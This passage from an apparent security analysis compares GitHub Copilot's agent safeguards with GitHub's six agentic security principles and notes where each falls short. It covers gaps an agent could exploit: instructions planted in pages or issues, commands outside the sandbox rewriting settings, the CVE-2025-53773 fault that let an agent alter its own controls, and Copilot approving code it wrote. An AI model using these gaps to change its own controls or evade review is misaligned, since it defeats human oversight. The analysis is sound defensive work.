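VS Code now follows this principle in part. Copilot sessions take their terminal rules from the user's personal settings and ignore rules in the project, so a malicious repository or an edit to a project file can't add terminal rules. An older harness, Local, still accepts project rules, but VS Code will drop that harness in February 2027.

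The confirmation for sensitive files is weaker. According to VS Code's documentation, it doesn't reliably catch changes made by shell commands, and automatic approval can bypass it. The user's personal settings are also stored in an ordinary file in their account, which a command running outside the sandbox can normally change. The sandbox prevents this only if its limits protect that file.

The replacement for the Local harness is also less strict in one respect. Local could prompt the user for approval before contacting a website and again before giving the page's text to the model, while Copilot sessions prompt only before contacting the site. Local's second prompt gave a careful user a chance to notice instructions planted in the page, though many people would probably have approved it by habit.

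Companies can move the settings off the developer's machine. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* announced a way to stop developers from turning on automatic approval. An administrator keeps the policy in a repository on GitHub, and Copilot downloads and applies it. The following month, GitHub (2026) extended these settings to the Copilot app and the cloud agent. They protect better than a personal settings file as long as the agent cannot write to the repository that contains them.

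The cloud agent needs another safeguard, because some of its configuration files are in the repository it works on. It could also propose a change to its own instructions or MCP servers in the pull request for `parse_date`. GitHub recommends naming a team as the owner of these files and requiring that team's approval for any edit. The project's administrators have to set this up themselves.

### GitHub's security principles and the record

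*How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (GitHub, November 2025) sets out the principles behind GitHub's agents. ZenML's *Agentic Security Principles for AI-Powered Development Tools* (2025) lists six rules that GitHub developed for its hosted agents, particularly the cloud agent. The table compares these rules with how the cloud agent works now.

| Principle | How the cloud agent follows it | Where it falls short |
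|---|---|---|
| Make all context visible to users | GitHub filters hidden characters | A maintainer may still overlook visible instructions in a long issue |
| Put a firewall around the agent | The firewall is on by default | It doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps |
| Limit access to sensitive information | The agent gets one repository and only the secrets meant for agents | It can read and change files that administrators told Copilot to ignore |
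| Prevent irreversible changes without human approval | The agent can't push to the main branch, and workflows wait for a person | Administrators can let workflows run without approval |
| Attribute actions to both the user and the agent | Commits name Copilot as author and the requester as co-author, with a link to the session's log | A careless reviewer can still accept a correctly labeled change |
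| Gather context only from authorized users | Only people with write access can give the agent instructions directly | An assigned issue may contain a stranger's text |

Attribution has proved the most reliable. GitHub announced in April 2026, in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, that the agent now signs every commit, which lets others confirm that the agent made it and that nobody has altered it since. Before that, repositories that required signed commits couldn't use the agent. Attribution helps people investigate harmful changes but doesn't prevent them.

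The rule about authorized users is harder to apply when nobody starts the task by hand. Copilot can now run automatically when an event occurs, such as someone opening an issue, which anyone can do on a public project. VS Code's guidance is to limit the tools available to such automations and, where appropriate, to require write access to trigger them.

GitHub's 2026 changes have weakened the principle of human approval most. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option that lets Copilot's approval count toward a repository's required approvals. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Any new commit cancels Copilot's approval.

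The announcement doesn't exclude pull requests written by the cloud agent. If the option works on those too, a developer could assign issue 42, Copilot could write and approve the fix, and the same developer could merge it. The developer's own approval still wouldn't count, but no second person would have looked at the code. GitHub advises using Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, not replace them. A team that wants the new option could restrict it to low-risk files such as documentation and keep a human reviewer for source code, workflows and agent settings.

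None of the six rules directly addresses the fault behind CVE-2025-53773, which let an agent change its own controls. GitHub came closer to addressing it in March 2026 with Agentic Workflows, a related product that runs agents inside a repository's automated jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so the design keeps secrets away from the agent and checks all its writes before they take effect.

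These comparisons concern the design of Copilot's controls, and there is less evidence on how well the controls work. The Application card says that GitHub tests its agents against attempts to bypass their safeguards, but gives no success rates. Its description of the firewall and approval rules isn't enough to tell whether Copilot stops more attacks or accidents than Claude Code or Codex.
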